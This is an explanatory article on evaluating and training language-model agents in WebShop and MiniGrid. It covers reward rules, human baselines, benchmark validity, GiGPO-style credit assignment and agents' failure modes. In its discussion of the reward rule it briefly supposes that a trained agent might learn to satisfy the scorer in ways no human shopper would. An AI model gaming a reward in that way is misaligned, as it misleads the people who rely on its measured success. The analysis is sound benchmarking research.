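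That conclusion is a bit stronger than the test can support. The criteria gave reviewers a reason to add points for synonyms but no matching reason to deduct them, for instance when a product is mislabeled, so the manual score was almost certain to equal or exceed the automatic one. The reviewers also kept the formula's equal weights and partial credit, so the test shows how well the program matches words, but not whether a customer would have been satisfied. Finally, the paper doesn't report how often the reviewers would have changed a failure to a success, a figure needed to correct a success rate.

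All 200 purchases were made by people. An agent trained on the reward has had thousands of chances to find out what the program accepts, and it may learn to satisfy the rule in ways no human shopper would think of. The study did not test whether the rule is a lower bound for such an agent.

A few months later, some of the team proposed a fairer rule in *Towards an Enhanced, Faithful, and Adaptable Web Interaction Environment*. *Learning Language through Interactions with the Digital World* (Yang, 2023), a master's thesis by one of WebShop's creators, describes it in more detail. The new rule keeps the formula's structure but replaces the exact comparison of attributes and options with matching functions that recognise synonyms and similar spellings. The program also searches the rest of the product's text. If the customer wants the option "organic" and the product lacks that option but has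 "organic" in its title, the new rule gives credit.

| Shoppers | Scored by | Attributes | Options | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average workers | original rule | 71.7 | 50.5 | 72.4 or 74.9 |
| Average workers | proposed rule | 74.1 | 55.0 | 74.9 |
| Average workers | human reviewers | 75.3 | 57.0 | 76.3 |
| Experts | original rule | 78.1 | 56.1 | 81.5 |
| Experts | proposed rule | 85.2 | 64.9 | 87.7 |
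| Experts | human reviewers | 88.2 | 66.8 | 89.9 |

For the experts, the new rule closes about three-quarters of the gap between the program's scores and the reviewers', and it didn't score a purchase higher than the reviewers did in any of the 200 episodes. The rest of the gap comes mostly from numbers, because the program doesn't treat "three" and "3" as the same, and from words with two meanings, such as "blue", which can be a colour or a mood.

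The first row has two overall figures because Yang gives 72.4 in one table and repeats the WebShop paper's 74.9 in another. The lower figure looks more plausible. The reviewers raised the average workers' attribute and option scores by 3.6 and 6.5 points, so the overall rise of only 1.4 points implied by 74.9 would be surprisingly small.

The original rule understates experts' lead over average workers. Experts lead by 13.6 points in the reviewers' scores, but by only 6.6 or 9.1 points under the original rule, depending on which figure is used. This is probably because careful shoppers more often find products that fit the request but are described in different words, which lowers their scores under the rule. If capable agents shop the same way, the rule may also understate their lead over weaker ones.

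Some of this may not apply to the code that people now download. Yang describes the original rule for comparing options as exact matching, but *ShopSimulator*, following WebShop's implementation, uses fuzzy matching, which tolerates small differences in wording. The released code may therefore be more lenient than the version the reviewers tested.

### What the human baseline means

Papers on WebShop often compare an agent's success rate with the human experts' 59.6%. These experts were crowd workers chosen for their scores on WebShop tasks. The WebShop team gave each candidate five practice tasks, scored them by the same rule it uses for agents, and kept the 13 workers whose average reward was above 0.75. It labeled the top seven "experts", and five of those took part in the final evaluation.

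These workers shopped for an imaginary customer and followed rules that real shoppers don't, such as ignoring the photographs. They earned 70 cents for each completed episode and were told in their instructions that the score would not affect their pay. They therefore earned nothing extra if they kept looking after finding a passable product. So the 59.6% partly measures their patience and how well they guessed which words the program would accept.

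An agent that scores above 59.6% has beaten the average of five crowd workers at WebShop's version of shopping, but that average isn't the highest possible score. The best single worker succeeded 69.5% of the time and the worst 10%. The choice oracle, which can see the hidden labels, reached 87.8% using the experts' last queries. The experts also lost more points to strict word matching than anyone else did. AgentGym's small Llama 2 model has since reached 76.5%, though few people would take that as proof that it shops better than a person.

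### Task validity and outcome validity

A test like this can fail in two ways, which Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, call failures of outcome validity and task validity. A test has outcome validity if a positive result means that the agent completed the task. It has task validity if the agents that can complete the task are exactly those with the ability the test is meant to measure. They examined ten popular agent benchmarks and found problems with outcome validity in seven and with task validity in seven.

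Strict matching is a problem of outcome validity, because the agent has done what the customer asked but the program scores it as if it hadn't. In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues tell benchmark builders to accept expressions that mean the same as the correct answer, which the proposed WebShop rule is meant to do, and to count every end state that amounts to success. WebShop does fairly well on the second point, since a purchase other than the target can earn the full reward.

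Graders can overestimate or underestimate an agent's success. Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena, a set of simulated websites, overestimates agents' performance by 5.2% because of faults in its string matching. In other comparisons with human judgement, rule-based graders of web agents have tended to undercount success, as WebShop's rule did with human shoppers. For a new kind of agent, people need to check a sample of its purchases to learn which way the grader errs.

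Task validity is harder to judge, but one check is to test an agent with no relevant ability. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned empty responses succeeded on 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, because some of those tasks were impossible and doing nothing counted as the right answer. WebShop's nearest equivalent is the fixed rule, which succeeds on 9.6% of requests. That is low enough for a success rate of 60% or 70% to be evidence of ability, but the rule's task score of 45.6 shows that a program can get nearly half the maximum score without reading the product pages.

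The checklist also recommends an automatic solver, to prove that the tasks can be done. The choice oracle is close to one, but even with the experts' last queries, it found no purchase that earned the full reward for about 12% of requests. Those requests can still be met in the full catalogue, which contains the target product that would earn a reward of 1. But a shopper may have no fair way of recognising the target if the deciding label is "high quality".

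## What language-model agents score in WebShop, and why the figures differ

Published success rates for language-model agents in WebShop range from 0% to 100%, and they don't rise consistently with date or model size. In a June 2026 paper, a 7-billion-parameter model trained in WebShop succeeded on 78.3% of requests. A 397-billion-parameter model without that training succeeded on 17.2%, less than half the rate a prompted model had reached in 2022. Training in WebShop and the details of the test seem to explain more of this spread than shopping skill does.

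### Scores since 2022

The WebShop paper of July 2022 reported success rates of 29.1% for its best agent and 59.6% for human experts. Three months later, Yao and colleagues reached 40.0% on the same 500 test requests by prompting PaLM-540B with ReAct. The same model scored 30.1% without written thoughts, so nearly all of its lead over the WebShop paper's trained agent came from the thoughts. They helped the model connect the customer's words to a seller's. In one episode, it reasoned that a bench with the option "39x18x18inch" would suit a customer who wanted a space-saving ottoman.

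For the next few years, many researchers kept the model's weights fixed and improved the code around it. In 2023, LASER brought GPT-4 to 50.0% this way. *Reflect before Act* (2025) has the model review its earlier actions before choosing the next one. In that paper, plain ReAct succeeded on 29% of requests, and the review added 32 percentage points.

Training on rewards then produced a larger jump. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, from May 2025, introduced GiGPO, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, reached 75.2% with it. A year later, Wang and colleagues raised the same model's figure to 78.3%.

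| Date | Agent | Trained in WebShop | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Small models trained on human demonstrations | yes | 29.1% |
| October 2022 | PaLM-540B with ReAct | no | 40.0% |
| 2023 | GPT-4 with LASER | no | 50.0% |
| May 2025 | Qwen2.5-7B with GiGPO | yes | 75.2% |
| June 2026 | Qwen2.5-7B with Wang and colleagues' method | yes | 78.3% |
| June 2026 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | no | 18.0% |
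| June 2026 | Qwen3.5-397B | no | 17.2% |

Training a model affects its score more than the choice of training method does. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on 7.8% of requests. Training with plain Group Relative Policy Optimization raised its success rate to 66.1%, and using GiGPO instead added another 9 points.

### How GiGPO assigns credit

Plain group training has the fault described earlier: a sensible search gets a bad mark if the attempt later goes wrong. GiGPO keeps the comparison between whole attempts and adds a comparison between single clicks. One round of training on one request goes like this:

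1. The model attempts the same request eight times, always starting from the same page.
2. An attempt earns 10 if the purchase fully meets the request and 0 otherwise, with a deduction of 0.1 for each invalid action.
3. The program subtracts the group's average from each attempt's total. The result is the episode-level advantage, A_E, and every action in the attempt receives it.
4. The program looks for pages that turned up more than once, in different attempts or within one attempt, and collects all the actions that the model took from each of them.
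5. Each of these actions gets a discounted return, R_t = γ^(T−t) · R, where R is the final reward, T is the last step, t is the step of the action and γ is 0.95. An action that comes long before the successful purchase therefore counts for a little less.
6. The program subtracts the average return of all the actions taken from that page. The result is the step-level advantage, A_S.
7. The sum A = A_E + A_S decides how far training raises or lowers the probability of the action.

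The original method also divides each difference by the group's standard deviation, which gives extra weight in training to very easy and very hard requests. The version that reached 75.2% omits this division.

The paper illustrates the method with a page of search results. In one attempt, the agent opens the second product, sees that it is wrong, goes back, opens the first product and buys it. In another, the agent turns to the next page of results and never finds a match. The numbers below assume that the first attempt took five actions in total, with no options to select, and that the group contains only these two attempts.

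| Action on the results page | Discounted return | A_S | A_E | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the first product (right) | 9.50 | +3.48 | +5 | +8.48 |
| Open the second product (wrong) | 8.57 | +2.55 | +5 | +7.55 |
| Turn to the next page | 0 | −6.02 | −5 | −11.02 |

Opening the right product ranks above opening the wrong one, but only because of the 5% discount per step. Opening the wrong product is still strongly reinforced, because the agent recovered from the mistake. Eight attempts usually separate the two better, since some of them will open the wrong product, buy it and earn nothing.

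When the GiGPO team removed either of the two comparisons from a 1.5-billion-parameter model's training, success fell markedly. The extra arithmetic takes about half a second of a six-minute training round, because the program reuses attempts the model has already made.

Training ran for 150 updates, each using 16 requests with eight attempts apiece. That makes 19,200 practice shopping trips before the test, while the untrained models in the table had made none.

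### What later methods changed

GiGPO can compare actions only if pages recur, as they do in WebShop. Wang and colleagues found that only 11.9% of the steps in their training runs reached a page that no other step reached. Their method, which credits an action with the rise in value from one page to the next, brought the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 71.2%, compared with 67.4% for GiGPO. Some of that gain may be unrelated to pages, since the GiGPO team raised the same model to 75.0% by adding two refinements from DAPO, a method for training models on single answers. The much larger model had the same score without those refinements.

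Fan and Liu (2026), in *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, object that two agents on the same page may not be in the same position. One may have just searched, while the other has already opened the first product, rejected it and come back. They have the same observation but different belief states. Opening the first product is sensible for the first agent and a waste of time for the second, but a training method that compares actions by page alone treats their clicks as alternatives from the same position.

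The obvious cure is to compare only steps with the same recent history, but then many steps have nothing to be compared with. In Fan and Liu's runs, 33.7% of WebShop steps received no signal from such a comparison, either because no other step shared their history or because all those that did had the same outcome. The two researchers fill the gap with an estimate of progress like Wang and colleagues':

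A_trans = V(next page) − V(current page)

The method calculates each page's value, V, several times, using shorter and longer histories, and weights each version by n/σ². Here n is the number of samples and σ² is the variance of their returns, plus a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. A longer history describes the agent's situation better but occurs less often, so the weights adjust how much history to use based on the data. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised success to 71.5%, compared with 67.6% for the best of the older methods in the same set-up.

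These gains are evidence about training methods, but the papers reuse each other's numbers. Wang and colleagues' figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro and for most of the rival training methods match the GiGPO paper's to the decimal. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (October 2026) reruns one rival method and takes its other comparison figures from earlier papers. A low score for an untrained model can therefore appear in several papers even though it was measured only once.

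### Scores of 100%

Two papers from early 2026 report success rates of up to 100%, but neither measures success on the first attempt at a new request.

In *GLOVE*, Yin and Du (2026) study agents that store past experience and look it up later. GPT-4o succeeded in 15% of rounds without a memory, 85% with a simple memory of earlier experience, and 100% with the best combination of memory and checking. Each figure comes from twenty rounds, so 15% is three successes. The agents first built up their memories in WebShop and then kept solving the same task. An agent that has recorded which query and clicks worked can repeat them, which is useful but has little to do with finding an unfamiliar product.

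*MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent try the same request several times. After a failure, the model is told that it did not complete the task and is prompted to write down what went wrong and a better plan. The next attempt starts with these notes. Qwen3-4B, trained to use them, succeeded on 66.4% of requests at the first attempt and on 100% by the fifth. These figures are Pass@k scores, which count a request as solved if at least one of the first k attempts succeeds.

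Pass@k rises steeply even without learning. If each attempt had an independent 66.4% chance of success, the share of requests solved within five attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.664)⁵ ≈ 0.996

So 100% is about what an agent would get from five independent attempts without notes. Real attempts are not independent, however, because some requests are harder than others and an agent tends to repeat its mistakes. An agent trained with ordinary GiGPO reached only 79.7% in the same comparison. An agent with a 50% chance on every request would solve 97% within five attempts, so the GiGPO agent must have been failing the same requests repeatedly. Yang and colleagues' training adds the ability to do something different after a failure.

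That ability depends on the agent finding out that it failed. A wrong purchase costs nothing in WebShop, but in a shop that charges, an agent that succeeds on its fifth attempt has already paid for four wrong products. The comparable figure for a first purchase is 66.4%, below GiGPO's 75.2%. Yang and colleagues point out that their training rewards the final attempt and does not reward doing well in the early ones.

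An unrelated paper with the same name, *MAGE* (2026), has a stronger teacher model guide a smaller one. With a Claude Sonnet teacher, Qwen3-8B succeeded on 84.0% of requests in a store with only a hundred products. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0% whichever model taught it, because it did not reliably write its actions in a format the program could read.

### Why large untrained models score so low

The models may score low because they lack information about how literally WebShop checks a purchase, because the limits on steps and memory are too tight, because they write invalid actions, or because they shop poorly. The average reward of a failed episode, calculated from the task score and the success rate as in the previous section, helps distinguish these explanations.

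| Agent | Task score | Success rate | Average reward when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule that buys the first result | 45.6 | 9.6% | 0.40 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27.6 | 17.2% | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.6 | 18.0% | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o | 31.8 | 23.7% | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.5 | 35.9% | 0.10 |
| PaLM-540B with ReAct | 66.6 | 40.0% | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with GiGPO | 86.2 | 75.2% | 0.44 |

All four large models have a lower task score than a rule-based agent that never reads a product page. An agent that buys the right product but misses an option, or buys a product that lacks one hidden label, typically earns at least half the reward. The models' failed attempts average only 0.10 to 0.17, so most of them must have earned nothing. In WebShop, an agent usually earns nothing because it didn't buy anything.

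If a failed purchase by these models earned 0.40 on average, like the fixed rule's, then roughly 60% to 75% of their failures ended without a purchase. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have bought something in only about half of its episodes, and about two-thirds of its purchases would have met the request in full. The 0.40 is an assumption, since the fixed rule faced a different set of requests, but no plausible value would make near misses the main problem. *ADaPT* (2023) describes the same pattern in agents that split a task into smaller ones when they get stuck. They often bought nothing after an earlier part of the task had failed. In that paper, a program that simply bought the first result scored 58.3 and had the lowest success rate of all.

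Unfamiliarity with strict matching therefore explains little of the gap. It may explain much of what remains after training, when the failures earn 0.44.

The step limits explain more of the difference. GiGPO's agents have 15 steps, and their prompt gives the number of steps taken so far but not the limit. A model learns to buy within the limit by running into it many times during training, but an untrained model gets no signal to buy that early. Human experts sometimes visited far more than 15 pages, so an agent that shopped as thoroughly would sometimes run out of steps before buying anything.

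The prompt also includes only the two most recent steps. An agent that rejected a product five steps ago has no record of it and may well open it again. The harness cuts off each reply, including the reasoning before the action, after 512 tokens, or very roughly 400 words. Wang and colleagues say they used the same limits for all the methods they evaluated. If that includes the untrained models, one that reasons at length could reach the cut-off before naming an action, and the harness would have nothing to carry out.

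Other kinds of invalid action should be less common here, because the prompt lists every permitted action. They can still ruin a test, as Llama-3.1-8B's 0% shows, since a model whose actions cannot be interpreted gets the same score as one that cannot do the shopping task.

Weak shopping ability can't account for the size of the gap, though it is the hardest explanation to rule out. PaLM-540B, a 2022 model, succeeded more than twice as often as Qwen3.5-397B did in 2026. PaLM's prompt included a worked example of a complete purchase, which the GiGPO prompt lacks. A ReAct prompt also helped a small model, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, raising its success rate from 7.8% to 19.5%. The average reward of its failures rose from 0.20 to 0.33, which suggests that it was completing more purchases.

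Wang and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-397B in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and the result supports the same conclusion. The model succeeded on 70.4% of the cleaning tasks, 70.4% of the cooling tasks, and none of the heating tasks. A model that can put a tomato in a fridge can presumably put it in a microwave, so the failure at heating looks like a misunderstanding about commands, which a little practice would clear up.

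So the gap between a trained small model and an untrained large one mostly reflects knowledge of this store and its harness. All four large models are also well behind the leading systems of late 2026, so their scores don't indicate how those systems would perform. A fair test of any untrained model would at least state the step limit, give the model room to reason and keep a record of the products it has seen.

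### Different tests under one name

The harness is only one of the things that vary. Papers that report "WebShop success" differ in at least ten ways.

| What varies | Values in use | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | 100, 1,000, 100,000 or 1.18 million products | A search returns up to 50 products, which is 50%, 5%, 0.05% or 0.004% of the store |
| Products per results page | 3 or 10 in *ADaPT* | More products per page mean more to compare at once |
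| Step limit | 12 for Yang and colleagues, 15 for GiGPO, 30 for Fan and Liu; others allow 25 or 50 | A low limit turns slow successes into zeros |
| Memory | The last two steps, the whole episode, or notes from earlier attempts | Short memory makes it hard to compare products or avoid repeating a search |
| Permitted actions | Listed at every step or left for the model to work out | A list prevents most invalid clicks |
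| Length of reply | 512 tokens for GiGPO, 1,024 for Yang and colleagues | A short limit penalises models that reason at length |
| Test requests | 500 in the WebShop paper, fewer in many later ones | Small samples may be easier or harder than the full set |
| Attempts that count | One, five or thirty | More attempts raise the score even without learning |
| Price limits | Drawn at random on start-up, or fixed | A tighter limit leaves fewer products that qualify |
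| Customer | Silent, or willing to answer questions | Answers replace guesses about what the request means |

Catalogue size probably has the largest effect. In a store with a hundred products, one search can return half the stock, so the right product is likely to be on the list whatever the query. The agent still has to recognise it and select the options, but there are fewer near-duplicates to confuse it with. The task is harder in one respect, because fewer alternatives would satisfy the customer equally well. Training also helps more in a small store. If GiGPO's 19,200 training episodes took place in a store with 1,000 products, the agent had about 19 episodes for every product.

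The GiGPO paper describes WebShop as having over 1.1 million products, but the paper's sample episode suggests that the training store was smaller. The request in that episode is for a men's tuxedo shirt, and the eighth search result is a women's pullover. A search of over a million products, a large share of them clothes, should return at least eight closer matches.

The request in the same sample is for a shirt with "needle sleeve" and "cotton heather", with the options given as "color: heather grey" and "size: 3t". It reads as if a program had strung the store's own labels together. In WebShop's original requests, crowd workers had turned such labels into ordinary sentences. If most of the requests in the GiGPO experiments look like this one, the agents faced an easier language problem than the human experts did, and the comparison between 75.2% and the experts' 59.6% doesn't mean much.

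Test samples differ too. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023) uses 50 requests and gives its main ReAct baseline 30 attempts at each, keeping the best. Yang and colleagues' percentages are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 test tasks. Even when two teams use the same number of requests, their tasks may differ, because the original software sets price limits at random, which can turn a success in one run into a failure in the next.

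Letting the agent ask the customer questions changes the task more than any of these. Most WebShop tests don't allow it, though real shop assistants ask questions all the time. *ReSpAct* (2024) lets the agent speak to the customer as well as think and act. On 100 requests, the agent succeeded 50% of the time when a person played the customer and 12% when the customer was simulated. Its task score with a person was 85.8, close to that of the best trained models. The average failure therefore still scored about 72, as the agent nearly always bought something close to the request.

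Finally, the training software changes. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) reran GiGPO on an old and a new version of the same software and reported the results in separate tables. A difference of two or three points between papers could come from the software version alone. Fan and Liu sensibly draw their conclusions only from methods they ran themselves under the same conditions.

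### How agents fail

Running out of steps is probably the most common failure among untrained models, for the reasons above. It has several causes, and the score of zero doesn't distinguish between them.

One problem is that agents get stuck in loops. In 2022, the WebShop team found that their agent could get stuck bouncing between two pages when it always took the action it rated highest, so they made it choose at random in proportion to its ratings. The GiGPO team found that models early in training often fall into repetitive loops or try actions that don't work. Their method benefits from the repetition, since a page that an agent visits four times provides four clicks to compare. Short memory makes loops more likely, because an agent whose prompt includes only the last two steps can't see that it is repeating a loop of three pages.

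Invalid clicks also use up steps. The "Buy Now" button exists only on a product's main page, so an agent that decides to buy while reading the description has to go back first. If it keeps clicking "Buy Now" instead, it will stay on the description until it runs out of steps. Even if the decision to buy was right, the episode scores the same as one in which the agent did nothing. The 2022 agent could not make this error, because it chose among the buttons on the page instead of writing out an action.

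When agents do buy something, they lose points most often on options, judging by the 2022 breakdown of scores. The tuxedo shirt's page, for example, offers three fits, four colours and ten sizes, and the customer wants one of the 120 combinations. The agent has to make three correct clicks before it buys. If it gets each one right 90% of the time, it will get all three right only 73% of the time. It also has to interpret the list of sizes, which runs from "small" to "3x-large" and then on to the toddler sizes "2t" and "3t".

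These failures need different remedies. Listing the permitted actions deals with invalid clicks, a longer memory helps with loops, and buying the best product seen so far when time runs out turns some zeros into partial rewards. None of these makes the model better at choosing products or options. Only wrong products and wrong options are shopping mistakes, and readers can't tell from a single success rate how many failures were of that kind.

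### How training shortens the search

Training on rewards makes agents take fewer steps. In 2022, it roughly halved the number of pages that the WebShop agent visited, but the agent got worse at selecting options. In a 2025 experiment with ROLL, a software library for reinforcement learning, the average number of actions fell from over 7 to about 4, while success rose from 37% to over 85%. Wang and colleagues' agents also take fewer steps and succeed more often than those trained with the plain method.

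Shorter episodes came with more mistakes in 2022 but fewer in later work such as Wang and colleagues', and a difference in rewards may explain this. The 2022 agent trained on WebShop's own reward, which gives partial credit for near misses. GiGPO and the methods that follow it give a reward of 10 for a full success and nothing for a near miss. An agent trained this way gains nothing from a hasty purchase that misses an option, and it can only become faster by dropping steps that didn't help.

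Many steps take time without helping the agent, so a shorter episode that leaves them out is better. Loops, invalid clicks and second looks at rejected products add no information, and an agent gains nothing by continuing to search after it has found a full match.

But an episode can be too short to include useful steps. A purchase takes at least one search, one click to open the product, one click for each option and one click to buy, which makes four actions when there is one option. An agent that averages about four actions can rarely read a description, return to the results or open a second product, so it nearly always buys the first product it opens.

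That can work well in a store the agent knows, where titles and options are good guides to the hidden labels. It would be risky where they are not. GiGPO's arithmetic contains a slight bias in this direction. Suppose an agent on a product page could buy at once, with probability p of full success, or first open the description and come back, which takes two more steps and raises the probability to p′. The comparison between whole attempts ignores the extra steps, while the comparison between clicks discounts them, so the two choices come out equal when

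p′ = 2p / (1 + γ²)

With p = 0.75 and γ = 0.95, p′ is about 0.79, so reading the description has to raise the chance of success by nearly 4 percentage points before training will favour it. Giving up smaller gains for speed may be reasonable in a simulation, where a wrong purchase only means a missed reward. But a customer who has to send back the wrong blackout shade would want the agent to check the description even for a much smaller gain.

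The number of steps alone doesn't show whether an agent has become efficient or careless. It would help to know how often the agent reads the description when the title doesn't show whether a product meets a condition, and whether its option score falls as its episodes get shorter. The 2022 paper revealed the loss by reporting option scores next to path lengths.

Training also reduces the variety between an agent's attempts at the same task. In ALFWorld, the GiGPO team found that the eight attempts at each task grew more alike until, late in training, nearly all of them passed through the same situations. Success was above 80% by then, and the team takes the similarity as a sign that the agent has learned a coherent strategy. But when that strategy fails on a request, the agent has nothing else to try, which is consistent with the GiGPO agent's repeated failures in Yang and colleagues' experiment.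 *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trains agents across several attempts at the same task, and they keep more of the original model's variety than agents given ordinary reward training. Whether that variety is useful depends on whether the agent gets another attempt.

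## Exploring a MiniGrid world with a limited view

A trained WebShop agent can often succeed by buying the first product it opens. MiniGrid tasks seldom allow this shortcut, because the key or ball the agent needs may be somewhere it hasn't looked yet. The agent has to search and keep track of what it has found.

### Tiles, actions and missions

A MiniGrid world is a rectangle of tiles. Each tile is empty or contains one object: a wall, door, key, ball, box, patch of lava or goal square. Keys, balls, boxes and doors come in six colours, and a locked door opens only for an agent carrying a key of the same colour. The agent occupies one tile, faces one of four directions and can carry one object at a time.

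The same seven actions exist in every MiniGrid environment.

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Turn left | turns the agent 90 degrees on the spot |
| Turn right | turns it the other way |
| Move forward | moves it one tile, if nothing blocks the way |
| Pick up | takes the object on the tile ahead |
| Drop | puts the carried object on the tile ahead |
| Toggle | opens or closes the door ahead, or opens a box |
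| Done | nothing, in most environments |

An action with nothing to act on, such as picking up from an empty tile, changes nothing but still uses a step.

Each episode comes with a mission, a written instruction such as "go to the green ball". In most environments, the program also generates a new random layout from a number called a seed. The same seed always gives the same layout. An add-on in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.wrappers* makes an environment cycle through a fixed list of seeds. This lets testers give every agent the same layouts, but an agent that trains on a short list may memorise those layouts.

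### What the agent sees

By default, the agent sees a 7-by-7 area that extends six tiles ahead of it and three to each side, and it sees nothing behind it.

The environment describes each tile with three numbers that give the object's type, its colour and, if it is a door, whether it is open, closed or locked. Unseen and empty tiles have different codes, so the agent can tell them apart. The observation also includes the mission and the direction the agent faces, but not its coordinates. To build a map, the agent must work out its position from its past turns and moves.

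The view hides more of a larger grid, so the largest and smallest standard versions of Door Key are very different tests of exploration. The largest has 16 by 16 tiles, and the view covers at most 19% of them. The smallest is 5 by 5, and its outer walls take up 16 of the 25 tiles. There the view is wider than the whole room, and the agent can see whatever was behind it by turning around.

Environments also differ in whether the agent can see through walls. In the BabyAI paper, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues write that the agent cannot see through walls or closed doors. *API Reference*, an unofficial guide to the library, lists this as the default, but each environment can change it. The sample environment in the Farama Foundation's *Tutorial on Creating Environments* lets the agent see through walls, with a comment that this is for "maximum speed". An agent there could spot a key in the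 next room without opening a door, so testers who build on the sample without changing this setting get a much easier search than the BabyAI paper describes.

### How the reward falls with time

The usual reward for completing a mission is

r = 1 − 0.9 · n / n_max

where n is the number of steps used and n_max is the number allowed. With a limit of 100 steps, an agent that succeeds at step 20 earns 0.82 and one that succeeds at step 80 earns 0.28. Success on the very last step still earns 0.1, while failure earns nothing. Stepping into lava ends the episode with 0, the same as running out of time. There is at least one exception to the range from 0 to 1: in an environment called Dynamic Obstacles, a collision earns −1.

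The reward for success depends on the step limit as well as the number of steps taken. The tutorial's 10 by 10 sample environment has a limit of 400 steps, so success at step 80 earns 0.82, the same as success at step 20 under a limit of 100. Average rewards from environments with different limits are therefore not comparable.

An average reward also mixes speed with success. Suppose each mission allows 100 steps. One agent completes every mission at step 80, and another completes 40% of its missions, each at step 20. Their average rewards are 0.28 and 0.33, so the agent that fails most of its missions scores higher. Reporting success rates separately would show that the first agent completes 100% of its missions and the second 40%.

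### BabyAI's language of instructions

In most MiniGrid environments, the instruction follows one sentence pattern with a few blanks, such as "go to the {colour} {object}". BabyAI adds a grammar that generates instructions from parts. Its four basic requests are to go to an object, pick one up, open a door, and put one object next to another.

The grammar accounts for the 2.48 × 10¹⁹ possible instructions mentioned earlier. A description of an object has an article ("a" or "the"), one of six colours or none, one of four types, and one of four locations, such as "behind you", or none. That makes 2 × 7 × 4 × 5 = 280 descriptions, of which 70 are of doors. The agent can go to any of the 280, pick up any of the 210 that aren't doors, open any of the 70 doors, or put one of 210 next to one of 280. These add up to

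c = 280 + 210 + 70 + (210 × 280) = 59,360 clauses

If there are c possible clauses, one clause or two joined by "and" can be written in s = c + c² ways. A full instruction is one of these, or two joined by "then" or "after you", which gives s + 2s² ≈ 2.48 × 10¹⁹ instructions. About 96% of them have four "put" clauses. The total is this large mainly because a few simple requests can be combined in many ways, rather than because the tasks vary widely.

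BabyAI also includes a verifier, a program that checks whether the agent's actions fulfilled the instruction. If the instruction is "go to a red door", any red door counts. Instructions often leave out necessary steps. An agent told to open a door may first have to find the key, or move a ball that blocks the way.

BabyAI's 19 levels combine 13 skills, including ignoring irrelevant objects, finding the way through a maze and unlocking doors without being told to. The BabyAI team wrote a bot that can complete every level. In the easiest level, with one object in one room, the bot needs about 5 steps on average. In a maze of nine such rooms, also with only one object, it needs about 71. The language demands are the same in both levels because there is only one object to go to, so the extra steps come from searching and walking further. A BabyAI success rate can therefore measure mostly instruction-following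 or mostly exploration, depending on the levels in the test.

### A search for a key

In the Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor*, the agent has to pick up a ball behind a locked door. The key is in another room, which the mission text doesn't identify. The foundation's *Locked Room* also has a key and a locked door, but its mission text identifies the room with the key. The agent still has to find its way, but it has much less reason to search at random.

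In a small invented task in the style of Key Corridor, the mission is "pick up the blue ball", and the agent has 100 steps. It starts at a junction, facing a locked red door. Passages to its left and right lead around corners to two small rooms with six floor tiles each. The agent knows that the red key is equally likely to be on any of these 12 tiles and that it may be inside a box, as it is in the Farama Foundation's MiniGrid task *Key In Box*.

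The agent goes left. From the entrance to the room it sees five bare tiles and a closed box on the sixth. As in the earlier example with twenty cells, the agent rules out the bare tiles, and the chance for each of the other seven rises to

(1/12) / (7/12) = 1/7

| Moment | What the agent has seen | Places left for the key | Chance that it is in the left room |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the junction | the locked door | 12, at 1/12 each | 6/12 |
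| Entering the left room | five bare tiles and a closed box | 7, at 1/7 each | 1/7 |
| Entering the right room | the key | 1, with certainty | 0 |

One look has cut the chance that the key is in the left room from a half to a seventh, without revealing where the key is.

Whether the agent should open the box before it leaves depends on how many steps each choice is likely to waste. Suppose that opening the box takes four extra steps and that coming back to it later would take 20. Opening it first wastes four steps whenever the key is in the right room, so the expected waste is 6/7 × 4 ≈ 3.4 steps. Leaving wastes 20 steps whenever the key is in the box, so the expected waste is 1/7 × 20 ≈ 2.9 steps. Leaving is slightly better here, but opening the box would be better if a return trip took more than 24 steps. A careful agent could sensibly do either, since it can only estimate these distances.

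In this episode, the agent leaves and finds the key in the right room. It picks up the key, walks back to the junction and toggles the red door open. It then has to drop the key before it can pick up the ball. If the whole episode takes 40 steps, the agent earns a reward of 0.64. The Farama Foundation's page for Key Corridor marks both "drop" and "toggle" as unused, which must be a mistake. If a harness left out the actions marked "unused", no agent could get through the locked door.

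### Why the agent needs memory

An agent that chooses each action from the current observation alone has trouble with this task. When it returns from the left room and faces the red door again, its view, direction and mission are the same as at the start, so if it turned left the first time, it turns left again. The left room also looks the same after the agent has searched it, so the agent can go back and forth until it runs out of steps.

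Choosing between left and right at random would help, though the agent would make one extra visit to the left room on average. A rule written for this layout, such as going straight across the junction after leaving a room, could also work, but it may fail in the layout a new seed produces. Sometimes the agent can see traces of its earlier actions, because an opened door stays open until the agent closes it.

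Such workarounds fail in the Farama Foundation's *Memory* environment. The agent sees an object in its starting room, then walks down a hallway to a fork with a different object at each end. It has to go to the one that matches the first object. Nothing at the fork shows which object that was, so an agent without memory has to guess and will be right half the time.

BabyAI's bot stores two things a good explorer needs to store, a record of every tile it has seen and a stack of unfinished goals. When it needs an object it hasn't found, it heads for the nearest unexplored tile. If it finds a locked door on its way to a ball, it puts "find the key" on top of the stack, completes that, and then resumes the walk to the ball.

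A language-model agent needs similar information, but the harness can supply some of it. In *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability*, Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte (2026) give the model a text map that shows the agent's position and everything seen so far, with a question mark for each unknown cell. In effect, the harness maintains the belief state, and the test mostly measures how well the model uses it. A full record of past observations is not the same as a usable belief state. Giving the model a longer series of past maps made it perform worse, because the redundant maps led to confusion and looping.

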